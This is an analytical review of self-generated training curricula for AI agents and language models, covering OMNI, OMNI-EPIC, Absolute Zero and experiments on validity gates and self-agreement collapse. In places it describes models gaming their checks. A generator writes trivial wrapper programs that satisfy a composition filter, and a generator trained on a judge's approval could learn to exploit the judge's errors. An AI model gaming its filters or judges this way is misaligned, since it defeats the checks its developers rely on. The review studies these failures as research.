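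How much this matters depends on the mix of levels. In Sokoban, where most random levels are impossible, a level that the solver has never solved is probably a bad one. Rejecting such levels would mostly discard good training material in a setting where nearly every level is solvable. The generator may still produce something similar to a rejected level once the solver has improved. ACCEL makes this more likely by changing levels in small steps, such as adding one box to a Sokoban puzzle.

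Some environments allow a better test. In a plain maze, a path-finding program can quickly check whether any route leads to the goal, and Beukman and colleagues used such a search to compute exact regret. Mead and colleagues adopted their rule because exact checks are often intractable in more complex environments. Another option in those environments is to have the proposer complete the task first, as in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' scheme, which shows that the task is possible even if the solver fails every attempt.

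## Learning progress spent on trivial variants, and language models as judges of interest

A proposer that completes its own task first proves that the task is possible, but practising it may still be a waste of time. Suppose a household robot has learned to lay a table. Laying it with the forks slightly further left is also possible, and the robot may need some practice to get this right every time. The same is true of endless other arrangements. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use the example of rearranged silverware to illustrate how a curriculum can exclude every task that is too easy or too hard and still contain countless pointless ones. They therefore ask a language model which tasks are interesting.

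### The noisy TV

An earlier form of the problem comes from research on curiosity, where an agent chooses its own experiences and earns a reward for whatever it predicts badly. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the noisy TV problem, in which such an agent gets stuck in front of a television showing static. The agent never gets better at predicting the random pixels, so it keeps earning the same reward for watching them.

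Learning progress was one answer to this. An agent rewarded for reducing its error, instead of for the error itself, gains nothing from static, though estimation noise can still make a coin toss look like progress. Zhang and colleagues similarly prefer learning progress to regret because regret can favour tasks whose outcomes depend mostly on chance.

Trivial variants still pass a learning-progress filter, because the agent really does improve at them. Suppose an agent in a building game can always collect one piece of wood, but collects two only 60% of the time and three only 50% of the time. Practice raises both rates, so both tasks show learning progress, and so do collecting four pieces and five. The agent has never made a stone pickaxe, and its success rate on that task stays at zero. The task therefore shows no learning progress, even though it would teach the agent something new.

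### How OMNI computes learning progress

Zhang and colleagues adapted their measure from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents in Minecraft. At regular intervals a program tests the solver on every task. It first corrects each success rate t for luck, using the rate r that a player choosing random actions achieves:

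t_norm = (t − r)/(1 − r).

If random play succeeds 20% of the time and the solver 60%, the corrected success rate is 0.5. Without this correction, tasks that are easy to complete by accident look half mastered from the start, so the solver practices them too little. In a shorter comparison, solvers trained with the correction learned more tasks.

The program then keeps two running averages for each task. The first, p_recent, moves a tenth of the way towards each new result. The second, p_gradual, moves a tenth of the way towards p_recent, so it lags behind whenever the success rate is changing. Learning progress is the distance between them after a rescaling f:

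LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

The rescaling gives more weight to differences between low success rates. A gap between 10% and 20% counts as 0.19, while a gap between 80% and 90% counts as about 0.015, so the first successes on a hard task weigh roughly thirteen times as much as the last improvements on an easy one. A final step turns these values into sampling probabilities, and the highest-scoring tasks get most of the probability.

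### Ninety boring tasks and a thousand impossible ones

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They selected 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood, placing a furnace and making an iron pickaxe. Many of these require completing others first. They added 90 boring tasks, which all repeat a task a set number of times, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible tasks, which the program always recorded as failures. A curriculum that picks tasks at random therefore spends about 91% of its time on impossible tasks.

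The judge is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The program first adds the task with the highest success rate to a list of interesting tasks. It then asks GPT-3 which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do everything on the list, and labels those tasks boring. It repeats both steps with the unlabeled tasks until none are left. The program then cuts the sampling weight of each boring task to a thousandth of its original value.

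A second test used BabyAI, a small grid of rooms where the agent follows chains of up to five instructions. The judge was the newer GPT-4. In the table, a task counts as learned if the solver succeeds at least 20% of the time, and the values are medians over ten runs.

| | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
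| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The solver avoided impossible tasks mainly because of the learning-progress measure, since a task that always fails shows no progress. The judge then kept the solver from practising repeats. The solver even learned more of the boring tasks when it hardly practised them, presumably because collecting seven pieces of wood takes little more skill than collecting one. A hand-written judge that contained the right labels did almost no better than the language models.

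That last comparison makes GPT-3 look somewhat better than it is. Its prompt contained three worked examples, one of which treated "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting for an agent that can collect wood. Zhang and colleagues had built the boring tasks on the same pattern, so GPT-3 mostly had to extend a rule it had been shown.

### What fools a novelty score, and what fools the judge

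Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that uses less compute, which measures how different a task's description is from earlier ones. They used a sentence-embedding model, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that similar sentences end up close together, and counted a task as boring if it fell in the same cluster as a known task. This worked as well as GPT-3 on numerical repeats.

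They then added the 105 pairs possible from the 15 interesting tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The embedding filter did significantly worse with these pairs included. "Collect coal" is worded much like "collect wood", while "collect wood and stone" is longer and has a different structure. The filter can therefore overrate the pair, which the agent can nearly do already, and underrate collecting coal, which is a new skill. Work on mathematics questions calls a related fault the "diversity illusion". GPT-3 worked better, and with its help the solver learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks in this shorter test, compared with 9 using learning progress alone.

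GPT-3 judged poorly in the version of the test that included synonyms, such as "gather wood" and "harvest wood" for "collect wood". It marked the synonyms as boring once the agent could do the original task, as most people would. But the agent knew no English. It received each task as a code for the words in it and had to learn each verb's meaning separately. Agents trained with GPT-3 as the judge learned 307 of the 630 possible tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone, while those trained with the hand-written judge learned 389. When Zhang and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that the agent knew no language, the number for GPT-3 rose to 393.

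They found the fault by comparing GPT-3 with the hand-written judge, but hand-written judges are practical only where someone can label the tasks. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object more generally that a language model trained on human writing estimates what a person would want to learn next, which may not help an artificial learner with a different design and different knowledge. They accept that the approach has worked in practice but doubt that it will extend to subjects people have not yet explored.

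Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 invent tasks in a simulated kitchen and write code to check whether the agent had completed them. After training, the solver could do 13 tasks at least 60% of the time, compared with 2 with learning progress on randomly generated tasks and none with random choice. This result is harder to interpret than the Crafter one because some of the lead may come from easier tasks. They evaluated solvers only on tasks that had come up in sampling, and GPT-4's suggestions could be as simple as finding the coffee machine, while a random task could require ten separate changes to the kitchen.

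### OMNI-EPIC: environments written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from choosing tasks to writing whole environments. The solver is a small simulated robot that can drive, turn and jump. An archive starts with three task descriptions written by people and records every task the robot has learned or failed.

1. The program picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, both solved and failed. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be interesting and within reach.
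2. A language model turns the description into Python code for the world, the reward, the end of an episode and a separate check for success. If the code does not run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A language-model judge compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new.
4. The robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar solved task.
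5. The success check decides whether the robot has learned the task. If not, the language model may change the environment or the reward and let the robot try again. After a set number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

Faldor and colleagues ran this loop five times with real training. In the run they describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. After learning to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the robot learned to cross one with both. It failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing.

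Failures also led to easier versions. One task sent the robot through ten randomly placed rocks and trees, and a collision ended the attempt. After the robot failed, the next version had nine obstacles in a regular grid, and a collision no longer ended the attempt. Making a failed task easier is sensible teaching, but it could also let a generator turn failures into successes by removing whatever made the task worth learning.

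The check for success is a weak point. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements agreed with it 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is less open to reward hacking than the training reward because the robot does not learn from it. But the check determines which tasks the archive lists as solved, and later tasks build on those. The published code also contains at least one mismatch. The description of a dodgeball task requires the robot to survive for 60 seconds, but the code counts 16 seconds as success. Faldor and colleagues also considered letting a model judge success from images, but found the models of the time too inaccurate.

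To see which parts mattered, they tested one version without the archive and another without the judge or any request for interesting tasks. Both produced less varied tasks than the full system. To measure variety, they converted each task's description and code into an embedding, placed it on a two-dimensional grid and counted the occupied cells. They ran each method three times without any training, assuming that the robot would solve every task. With only three runs per method, an exact two-sided version of the rank test they used gives p = 0.1 even if every run of one method beats every run of another. The measure also has a known weakness, since the Crafter experiments had already shown that a longer sentence can look like a new skill when tasks are compared by their embeddings.

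Faldor and colleagues' second measure counts tasks that the robot eventually solved, that were neither too easy nor too hard, and that a language model found interesting compared with those already solved. The full system beat both reduced versions over five runs with training, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. Because a language model's opinion is used both to filter tasks and to score the results, a system that filters by that opinion has an advantage whether or not the opinion is right. Results on target tasks would be an independent test, but they trained a separate policy for each task and say they offer no evidence of generalization across tasks. Their results therefore show that the judge changes which tasks the generator produces, but not whether those tasks make a better solver.

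### How hard the generators push against the judge

A judge's opinion is a proxy, and a flawed proxy can do more damage the more strongly something optimizes against it. In Crafter and BabyAI there was almost no such optimization, because the list of tasks was fixed in advance. The judge could make mistakes, but no generator could learn to exploit them.

OMNI-EPIC doesn't train its generator on the judge's verdicts. The language model's weights stay fixed, and rejected tasks don't enter the archive, so the model's prompts don't show which tasks the judge rejected. The filter is also mild, since rejecting 1 task in 23 is much weaker selection than choosing the best of a hundred.

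Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed tasks are pointless, and the judge rejects 95% of those and passes all the good ones. About 81 tasks then pass, and only 1 of them is pointless. Now suppose the generator earns a reward for each task that passes, and pointless tasks are easier to write. Training can move the generator towards pointless tasks that the judge misses. In the worst case, all 100 tasks are pointless and all 100 pass. The judge's accuracy on the first set of tasks therefore doesn't predict its accuracy on the second, even though the judge hasn't changed.

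Zhang and colleagues warn that, by Goodhart's law, any model will show pathologies once a system optimizes against it, so fine-tuning a generator to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting might eventually make the judge a poor indicator of what is interesting. They propose collecting human ratings of tasks during training and retraining the judge on them. Neither *OMNI* nor *OMNI-EPIC* tested whether the judge degrades in this way. OMNI-EPIC's count of interesting solved tasks would be a poor test, because a generator that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would probably raise the count. A direct test would need to compare runs with and without training on the judge's approval, using both human ratings and results on target tasks. One theorem-proving system comes closer to these conditions, since it rewards its generator with the score of a language-model judge called the Guide.

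### Two attempts to define interest

A formal definition could replace the judge's opinion with something a program can calculate. The observer-based definition by Hughes and colleagues uses ℓ(t, T), the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. Novelty requires that for every t and every later item T there is a still later item T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E is the average over chance. Learnability requires that for t < t′ < T

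E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A generator that writes "collect 2 wood", "collect 3 wood" and so on fails the first condition, as static does. An observer soon sees the pattern, and the later tasks are no harder to predict than the earlier ones.

The silverware example is less clear, because the result depends on what the observer tries to predict. If the table gains a fork each day and the measure of error includes the position of every fork, the layouts keep getting harder to predict. An observer who only predicts whether someone could eat at the table finds nothing new. Hughes and colleagues leave this choice to the observer and require only that the observer fix the measure of error in advance, without knowing the system. Their definition therefore rules out noise and repetition, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues gave that decision to a language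 model.

A training program also cannot evaluate the definition as written, because its conditions cover all future items. Hughes and colleagues allow a version with a time limit, and estimate that one large agent trained on billions of possible game-like tasks stopped producing novelty for a human observer after about a month. A program could approximate the time-limited version by training a predictor on a generator's past tasks and measuring its errors on later ones. This would assess a series of tasks after they were written, and would not show which task the generator should write next. It would also measure the predictor's accuracy, which may have little to do with how much the solver learns from the tasks.

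Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead start from the learner. They count the bits needed to describe its model of the world, plus the bits needed to record all its data using that model. An experience brings compression progress if it lowers this total. Suppose a sailor has filled a notebook with the times of high tide and then learns that the tides follow the moon. She can replace most of the notebook with a short rule and a few corrections, so learning this fact brings a lot of compression progress. A page of random digits or a second copy of the rule would bring none.

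This excludes the noisy TV, the coin toss and anything the learner has already mastered. It also gives trivial variants a low value without needing a list of what counts as trivial. A solver that understands "collect 3 wood" needs only a few extra bits for "collect 4 wood", so there is little left to compress. It also handles the synonyms from Crafter correctly. An agent that doesn't know English could merge two sets of experience into one by discovering that "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing, while a reader of English would gain nothing from it.

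The total is hard to measure. In its exact form, it is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data, which no algorithm can compute in general. Limiting the program's running time makes the length computable in principle, but finding the shortest program still means searching an enormous number of candidates. A neural network's prediction error is a practical substitute, since a model that predicts data well can also compress it, but the error doesn't include the size of the model.

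Another problem, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out, is that learning progress and compression progress can only be measured after the learner has trained on a task, while a generator has to choose tasks beforehand. They therefore define interest as *expected* future progress. A system could learn to predict this progress from experience, but each example might require a full round of training, the right answer changes as the learner improves, and it is hard to tell which of many tasks in a batch produced a gain.

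Their main result is that past progress carries information about future progress. In their mathematical setting, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows. The amount of progress to expect also depends on the assumed source of the data, and one standard assumption gives quadratically more than another for the same history. They report matching experiments on three very simple kinds of computer, which differ considerably from a neural network learning tasks.

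For a curriculum, the result suggests moving on from tasks that have stopped yielding progress. Zhang and colleagues give an example of why this rule shouldn't be applied too strictly. An agent that has learned to handle more and more delicate objects may never have managed to peel an egg, so its learning progress on eggs is zero. Yet its record with other objects suggests that it is nearly ready and only needs more attempts. They had some early success in getting GPT-4 to weigh this kind of evidence, which would let the model judge difficulty as well as interest.

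## Python puzzles: the Absolute Zero design, and what happens without a validity gate

A judge of interestingness has to guess whether a task is worth practising. A computer can largely settle a narrower question, whether a short program has a definite output, by running the program. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training system around that check. A language model writes small Python puzzles, a computer runs them, and the same model then tries to solve them. The system starts from a single example, a function that returns its input, and uses no questions or answers written by people.

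### One model, two roles and three kinds of puzzle

Each puzzle comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. Take a program that adds up the even numbers in a list. For the input [3, 4, 8] it returns 12. Hiding different parts of the triplet gives three kinds of puzzle:

- In deduction, the solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output, 12.
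- In abduction, it reads the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. The verifier runs the program on the solver's input, so [12] is as good an answer as [3, 4, 8].
- In induction, it reads several inputs with their outputs, plus a short message about the program, and has to write the program itself. The verifier tests the result on examples the solver has not seen, so memorising the visible ones does not help.

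For deduction and abduction, the generator reads a few earlier puzzles from the pool and an instruction to write something different. For induction, it takes a program already in the pool and writes new inputs and a message.

A proposal then has to pass the validity gate. The program must run without an error, return something, and avoid packages that could harm the machine. It must also give the same output when run a second time. Zhao and colleagues want programs whose output never varies, but no finite number of runs can prove that, and they settled on two to save compute. A program with two equally likely outputs passes this check half the time. One that gives a different output in one run out of a hundred, on average, passes about 98% of the time.

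The generator earns the guarded failure reward, which is 1 − p, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest for puzzles the solver rarely gets right. A proposal that fails the gate earns −1, so the gate keeps invalid puzzles out of the pool and trains the generator not to write them. Every valid puzzle enters the pool, even if it earned no reward.

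Training on the puzzles improved performance on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open-weight model, raised its average score on nine coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The new average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems chosen by people. Qwen's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code.

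Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, which helps show how much of this came from rewarding the generator. They used the general-purpose version of the same 7B model.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction puzzles only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Generator reads no earlier puzzles | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
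| Only the solver's answers earn reward | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training on the solver's answers alone raised the overall score by 5.6 points, and rewarding the generator as well added another 1.4. Two of the nine benchmarks are sets of 30 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. One AIME question moves the overall score by about 0.28 points, so five would account for the whole 1.4-point gain. Removing the earlier puzzles that the generator read before writing new ones lowered the score by 3 points. Those puzzles seem to have mattered more than the generator's reward.

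A small replication provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. A team of three spent about five days training a 3B model on one family of number puzzles. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* reports that accuracy on unseen puzzles rose by about ten points over 200 rounds. The generator did not learn to format its proposals until about round 180, so the model apparently practiced mostly on ready-made puzzles.

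### Variants that turned trivial or made no difference

Zhao and colleagues also list designs they tried and dropped. The most instructive was meant to make puzzles harder over time. About half the time, the prompt required the generator to build its new program from one to three earlier ones, and a filter discarded programs that didn't use all of them. The model often wrote a program f that passed its input to an earlier program g and returned the result unchanged. This satisfied the instruction and passed the filter, but the new puzzle was no harder than the old one. Zhao and colleagues suggest running the code and penalizing any f whose output matches g's. They did not test this, and a generator could probably avoid the penalty by adding 1 to the result.

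*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites Absolute Zero as a system whose generator tends to write trivial problems of the form f(x) = x. The clearest case that Zhao and colleagues themselves report involves only the composite programs they abandoned. In the design they kept, the generator would earn nothing for such a puzzle because the solver would get it right every time.

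Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator for complex code, using standard measures from software engineering, but this did little. Rewarding it for programs that differed from the examples in its prompt had no significant effect. When they drew those examples from recent puzzles instead of the whole pool, they saw signs of collapse, possibly because each batch then imitated the one before it.

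A few programs declared variables at the top that gave away the puzzle's answer. When Zhao and colleagues wrote code to strip these variables out, performance on the training puzzles dropped. They suggest that the stripping disrupted the generator's learning, because it was rewarded for a puzzle slightly different from the one it had written. Removing comments from the programs also lowered performance, perhaps because comments contained hints that made otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. The researchers left both the variables and the comments in.

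### Chae and colleagues change the reward

If the generator's reward were driving the gains, a substantially different reward should change the results. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, using Zhao and colleagues' code and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They replaced the generator's reward of 1 − p with the learnability score 1 − 2|p − ½|.

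This reverses the order of hard and moderately difficult puzzles. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts earned 0.875 under the old reward and earns 0.25 under the new one, while a puzzle solved four times in eight goes from 0.5 to 1. Final validation accuracy fell by only 2%, and the variety of the model's output hardly changed. The drop is too small to show that the old reward was better, but it suggests that the exact shape of the reward has a limited effect when the gate is in place.

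Under the original reward, the generator's puzzles became harder over training, as intended. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction puzzles from different points in a run and gave them all to the same two solvers, eight attempts each. The solve rate was lower on later puzzles, and since the solvers were fixed, the drop must have come from the puzzles.

They also compared the trained models with the originals at different numbers of attempts per question. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the originals matched or slightly outperformed them, though not by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that practice mostly taught the models to solve reliably what they could already solve occasionally. Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the generator the critical component. Their experiment gives this claim little support if they mean the generator's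 reward, but it may be true of the puzzles the generator supplies.

### Taking the gate away

All of these runs kept the gate. Pu and colleagues removed it in a controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not yet trained to follow instructions. They used only deduction puzzles. Each run began with 32 seed programs and lasted up to 700 training steps.

Their generator received the plain failure reward, so a puzzle the solver never gets right scores 1, whereas it would score 0 under Absolute Zero. This difference affects how far the results extend.

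Pu and colleagues varied the solver's reward, the way they measured p, and the gate. A grounded solver earned 1 for matching the program's actual output and 0 otherwise. A self-agreement solver, which had no access to that output, answered each puzzle sixteen times, and each answer earned the share of the sixteen that agreed with it. For the generator's reward, they measured p against either the actual output or the output the generator had supplied with the puzzle. With the gate on, a program entered the pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice; with the gate off, it only had to parse.

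| Generator's p measured against | Solver's reward | Gate | Python puzzles | Twin language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Actual output | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Actual output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Actual output | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
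| Actual output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The Python column gives accuracy on a separate set of output-prediction questions. Accuracy improved in every run with the gate and ended far below the untrained model's in every run without it. Pu and colleagues report the same pattern on tests of finding inputs and writing code. The table lacks one combination, a generator scored on its claimed output with a grounded solver and the gate on.

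The result for claimed outputs is surprising because that reward is very easy to game. If the generator claims a wrong output for an easy program, every correct answer counts as a failure, p falls to zero, and the generator gets the full reward. With the gate on, this apparently did no harm. A false claim affects the generator's score, but the program still enters the pool as a sound puzzle, and the self-agreement solver never uses the claim.

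### Programs with more than one right answer

The grounded solvers failed because the pool filled with ambiguous programs. Pu and colleagues found programs whose output depended on the order in which Python happened to store items, on how it displayed decimal numbers, or on side effects.

Suppose a program puts the words "ant", "bee" and "cat" into a set and then turns the set into a list. Python can store the words in a different order each time it starts, so the list may differ between runs. If all six orders are equally likely, a solver that understands the program perfectly matches the reference answer only one time in six.

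The generator earns a high reward from this program, as it would from any guessing game. Even under Absolute Zero's reward, the program earns about 0.60 on average over eight attempts, compared with 0.5 for a sound puzzle that the solver gets right half the time. The two-run check removes this incentive, because the program passes it one time in six. If each failure scores −1, the average reward falls to about −0.73.

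Ambiguity explains why a grounded solver would stop learning. It explains less clearly why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost nothing, since an uninformative reward would not obviously push the solver away from answers it already gets right. The same model was both generator and solver, so training it to write ambiguous programs may also have made its answers worse. Running the experiment with separate models would test this.

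### Sixteen answers that agree

The self-agreement solvers failed in a different way. Suppose a program prints 7, and ten of the solver's sixteen answers are 5 and six are 7. Each answer's reward is the fraction of the sixteen that match it, so each wrong answer earns 10/16, or about 0.63, and each right answer earns 6/16, or about 0.38. The average is 0.53, so training makes 5 more probable and 7 less probable. After enough rounds, all sixteen answers are 5 and each earns the maximum reward of 1. Every reward then equals the group average, so the rewards no longer provide any signal to correct the error.

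Pu and colleagues tracked this by measuring the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training puzzles. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost all wrong. With the gate, they report a gap near zero.

The gate probably helps, even though it never gives the solver the correct answer, because correct answers to a sound program all match while mistakes vary. Even a solver that is right 30% of the time may then give the correct answer more often than any other, so rewarding agreement pushes it towards the correct answer. A program that crashes or gives different outputs on different runs has no correct answer, but the solver can still earn reward by always giving the same one, such as 0, and this habit can spread to sound puzzles. Systems that treat the majority answer to a mathematics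 question as correct run a similar risk.

This also means that lower rewards may not filter low-quality tasks out of training. Pu and colleagues found that corrupted puzzles earned more reward than clean ones once the solver had settled on a false consensus.

### A language without ambiguity

Python may have contributed to these failures in ways that have little to do with the training method. The model had seen a lot of Python before, and Python programs can have unstable outputs. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a tiny language of their own, with two whole-number variables and fifteen operators. A typical expression might be

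ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ABS(y)),

which gives x − y if x is greater than y, and otherwise the absolute value of y. With x = 2 and y = 5, it gives 5. Every expression has exactly one whole-number output, unless it fails, for example by dividing by zero. The gate in this version requires an expression to work at all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2.

The self-agreement solvers collapsed again, from a baseline of about 0.53 to 0.38 and 0.18, while the grounded solvers stayed near the baseline, at 0.50 and 0.58. Neither ambiguous outputs nor familiarity with Python can explain the collapse in this language. Every expression, however strange, has one correct output, so a grounded reward always points the solver towards a right answer. Pu and colleagues describe this as the environment itself acting as a gate.

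That explains the absence of a collapse, but if the language made the gate unnecessary, the grounded solvers should also have learned as much as they did with the gate on, and they apparently did not. The test is too small to settle this, because each score comes from 150 questions and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A score of 0.58 without the gate is indistinguishable from 0.61 with it, and the gains over the baseline are also uncertain. The collapse to 0.18, however, is well outside that margin.

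### How much leakage the system can stand

Real gates let some bad tasks through. Pu and colleagues measured the effect by giving each program that failed the check a probability ε, the leak rate, of being admitted anyway. They tested seven leak rates from 0 to 1, always with a self-agreement solver and a generator scored on its claimed outputs.

The solver's training signal deteriorated before its validation accuracy did. At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the validation questions fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, but it fell to 0.004 at 0.40.

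A broader average over several kinds of test behaved differently. At a leak rate of 0.40 it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below the start only at 0.70. Pu and colleagues conclude that a broad average can hide a collapse on the task being practised. This is true if the only comparison is with the untrained model, but the loss at 0.40 is clear when compared with the run with a strict gate, which scored 0.619 on the same average.

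These thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems, because the leak rate is the share of failed programs that get in, while the share of bad programs in the pool also depends on how many proposals fail. If half of all proposals fail the check, a leak rate of 0.05 makes about 5% of newly admitted programs bad. If 90% fail, the same leak rate makes about 31% of them bad. A generator that drifts towards failing programs therefore increasingly contaminates the pool even though the gate has not changed. Someone running such a system would do better to monitor the share of bad programs in the pool, along with the gap between reward and accuracy.

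Pu and colleagues contrast their result with that of Plesner and colleagues (2026), who found that on fixed sets of tasks, training with a verifier that gave up to 15% wrong labels still recovered most of the performance of training with a clean one. The feedback between generator and pool may explain why training on self-generated tasks tolerates fewer wrong labels. But the solver in the leak experiment also never had correct labels, so the comparison changes two things. A sweep with a grounded solver would separate their effects.

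They also kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then opened it to a leak rate of 0.05, to test whether early leaks caused most of the harm. This run's accuracy fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 for a strict gate, and was 0.481 at step 500. This is hard to reconcile with the main sweep, where the same leak rate from the first step left accuracy at 0.668. Either a late leak is worse than a constant one, which would need explaining, or results vary a lot from run to run.

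### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

Pu and colleagues found that, with the gate off and a self-agreement solver, measuring p against real outputs made the collapse come sooner, even though it ought to make the generator more trustworthy. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that a grounded generator writes clean, well-structured programs, and the solver agrees with itself most easily on these, whether or not its answers are right.

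This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result under the strict gate. Such a gate admits only clean programs, so it should make the problem worse, but the same generator and solver reached 0.67 with it on. Pu and colleagues also argue elsewhere in the paper that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite.

A simpler explanation might be that a grounded generator earns its reward on puzzles the solver actually gets wrong. It would then steer practice towards puzzles where the solver's answers agree but are wrong, and rewarding self-agreement would strengthen the mistake. The generator scored on its own claims has no signal steering it towards those puzzles. Analysing what each generator wrote in the steps before the collapse could test this guess.

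The paradox may also be specific to the two Python runs, which both ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. In the small language, the grounded generator's solver ended at 0.38 and the other solver at 0.18, so grounding was associated with less damage by the end of training.

### What a strict gate leaves unsolved

With the gate fully closed, the system was stable but ran short of new puzzles. Late in training, only about 0.7% of the generator's proposals entered the pool, which is roughly one new puzzle per step at eight prompts per step and sixteen proposals per prompt. The solver learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while new puzzles were plentiful. It learned more slowly from old puzzles until about step 440, then stalled.

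Relaxing the gate did not help, since the share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat at leak rates up to 0.20 and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the generator, which could no longer produce new tasks in the narrow range of difficulty that still suited the solver. They suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. Adding them only once, at the start, may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues seeded their pool with problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at about the same coding performance, and it did worse at mathematics.

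The gate also accepts useless puzzles, as long as they run safely and give the same output every time. A program that returns its input unchanged passes, though the solver learns nothing from it. A program also passes if it multiplies a number by a large constant, keeps the remainder after dividing by another, and repeats this a thousand times. The solver has no realistic chance of working out the result without running the program.

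Liu and colleagues offer a way to describe what both programs lack. They use a two-part total much like the one behind compression progress, but P* here is the best model of the data X that a solver of limited size and computing time could hold:

|P*| + E[log 1/P*(X)].

The first part represents the structure available to learn, and the second represents what the model still can't predict. The copying program has little of either. The scrambler has little structure that the solver can grasp and a lot that it can't predict. A good puzzle has a substantial first part. Checking that a program gives the same output twice filters out programs that behave randomly, but not deterministic programs whose output the solver can't predict.

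Liu and colleagues argue that self-play stalls when a system keeps producing data without adding this kind of structure. They recommend bringing in outside information and giving the model more capacity as it improves. Their argument fits the shortage Pu and colleagues observed, but it provides no test for accepting or rejecting a single puzzle.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. They write that a strict gate kept self-play stable under every reward they tested, and that no reward did so without it. Their table supports both statements for Python puzzles, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.67 versus 0.007.

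But the experiments tested a narrow range of rewards. Every reward was 1 − p, measured in one of two ways. None was p(1 − p) or learning progress, and none included Absolute Zero's exception for puzzles the solver never gets right. The calculation for the shuffled list suggests that the exception alone would not have prevented the failure in the Python runs, though nobody has run that experiment. The gate, meanwhile, went from a strict check to admitting programs that crash. Such a large change will tend to make the gate look more important than a modest change to the reward.

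The experiment also used a single 4B model, and Pu and colleagues do not report repeating any run with a different random seed. These limits hardly matter for the collapse in Python, but they matter a good deal for the finer claims, such as the speed difference behind the paradox and the gap between grounded and self-agreement solvers under a strict gate (0.71 against 0.67). The odd result of the delayed leak shows how much could depend on a single run.

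Their small language is the best evidence against a general ranking of the gate and the solver's reward. With no gate there, the solver's reward determined whether performance stayed at the baseline or fell well below it. So a gate seems indispensable when tasks can be ambiguous and the generator has a reason to write ambiguous ones, but the solver's reward can matter more where the environment rules out ambiguity. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) proposes a design of this second kind, in which the generator chooses where to place tasks in an environment that can already verify the answers, instead of writing tasks freely.

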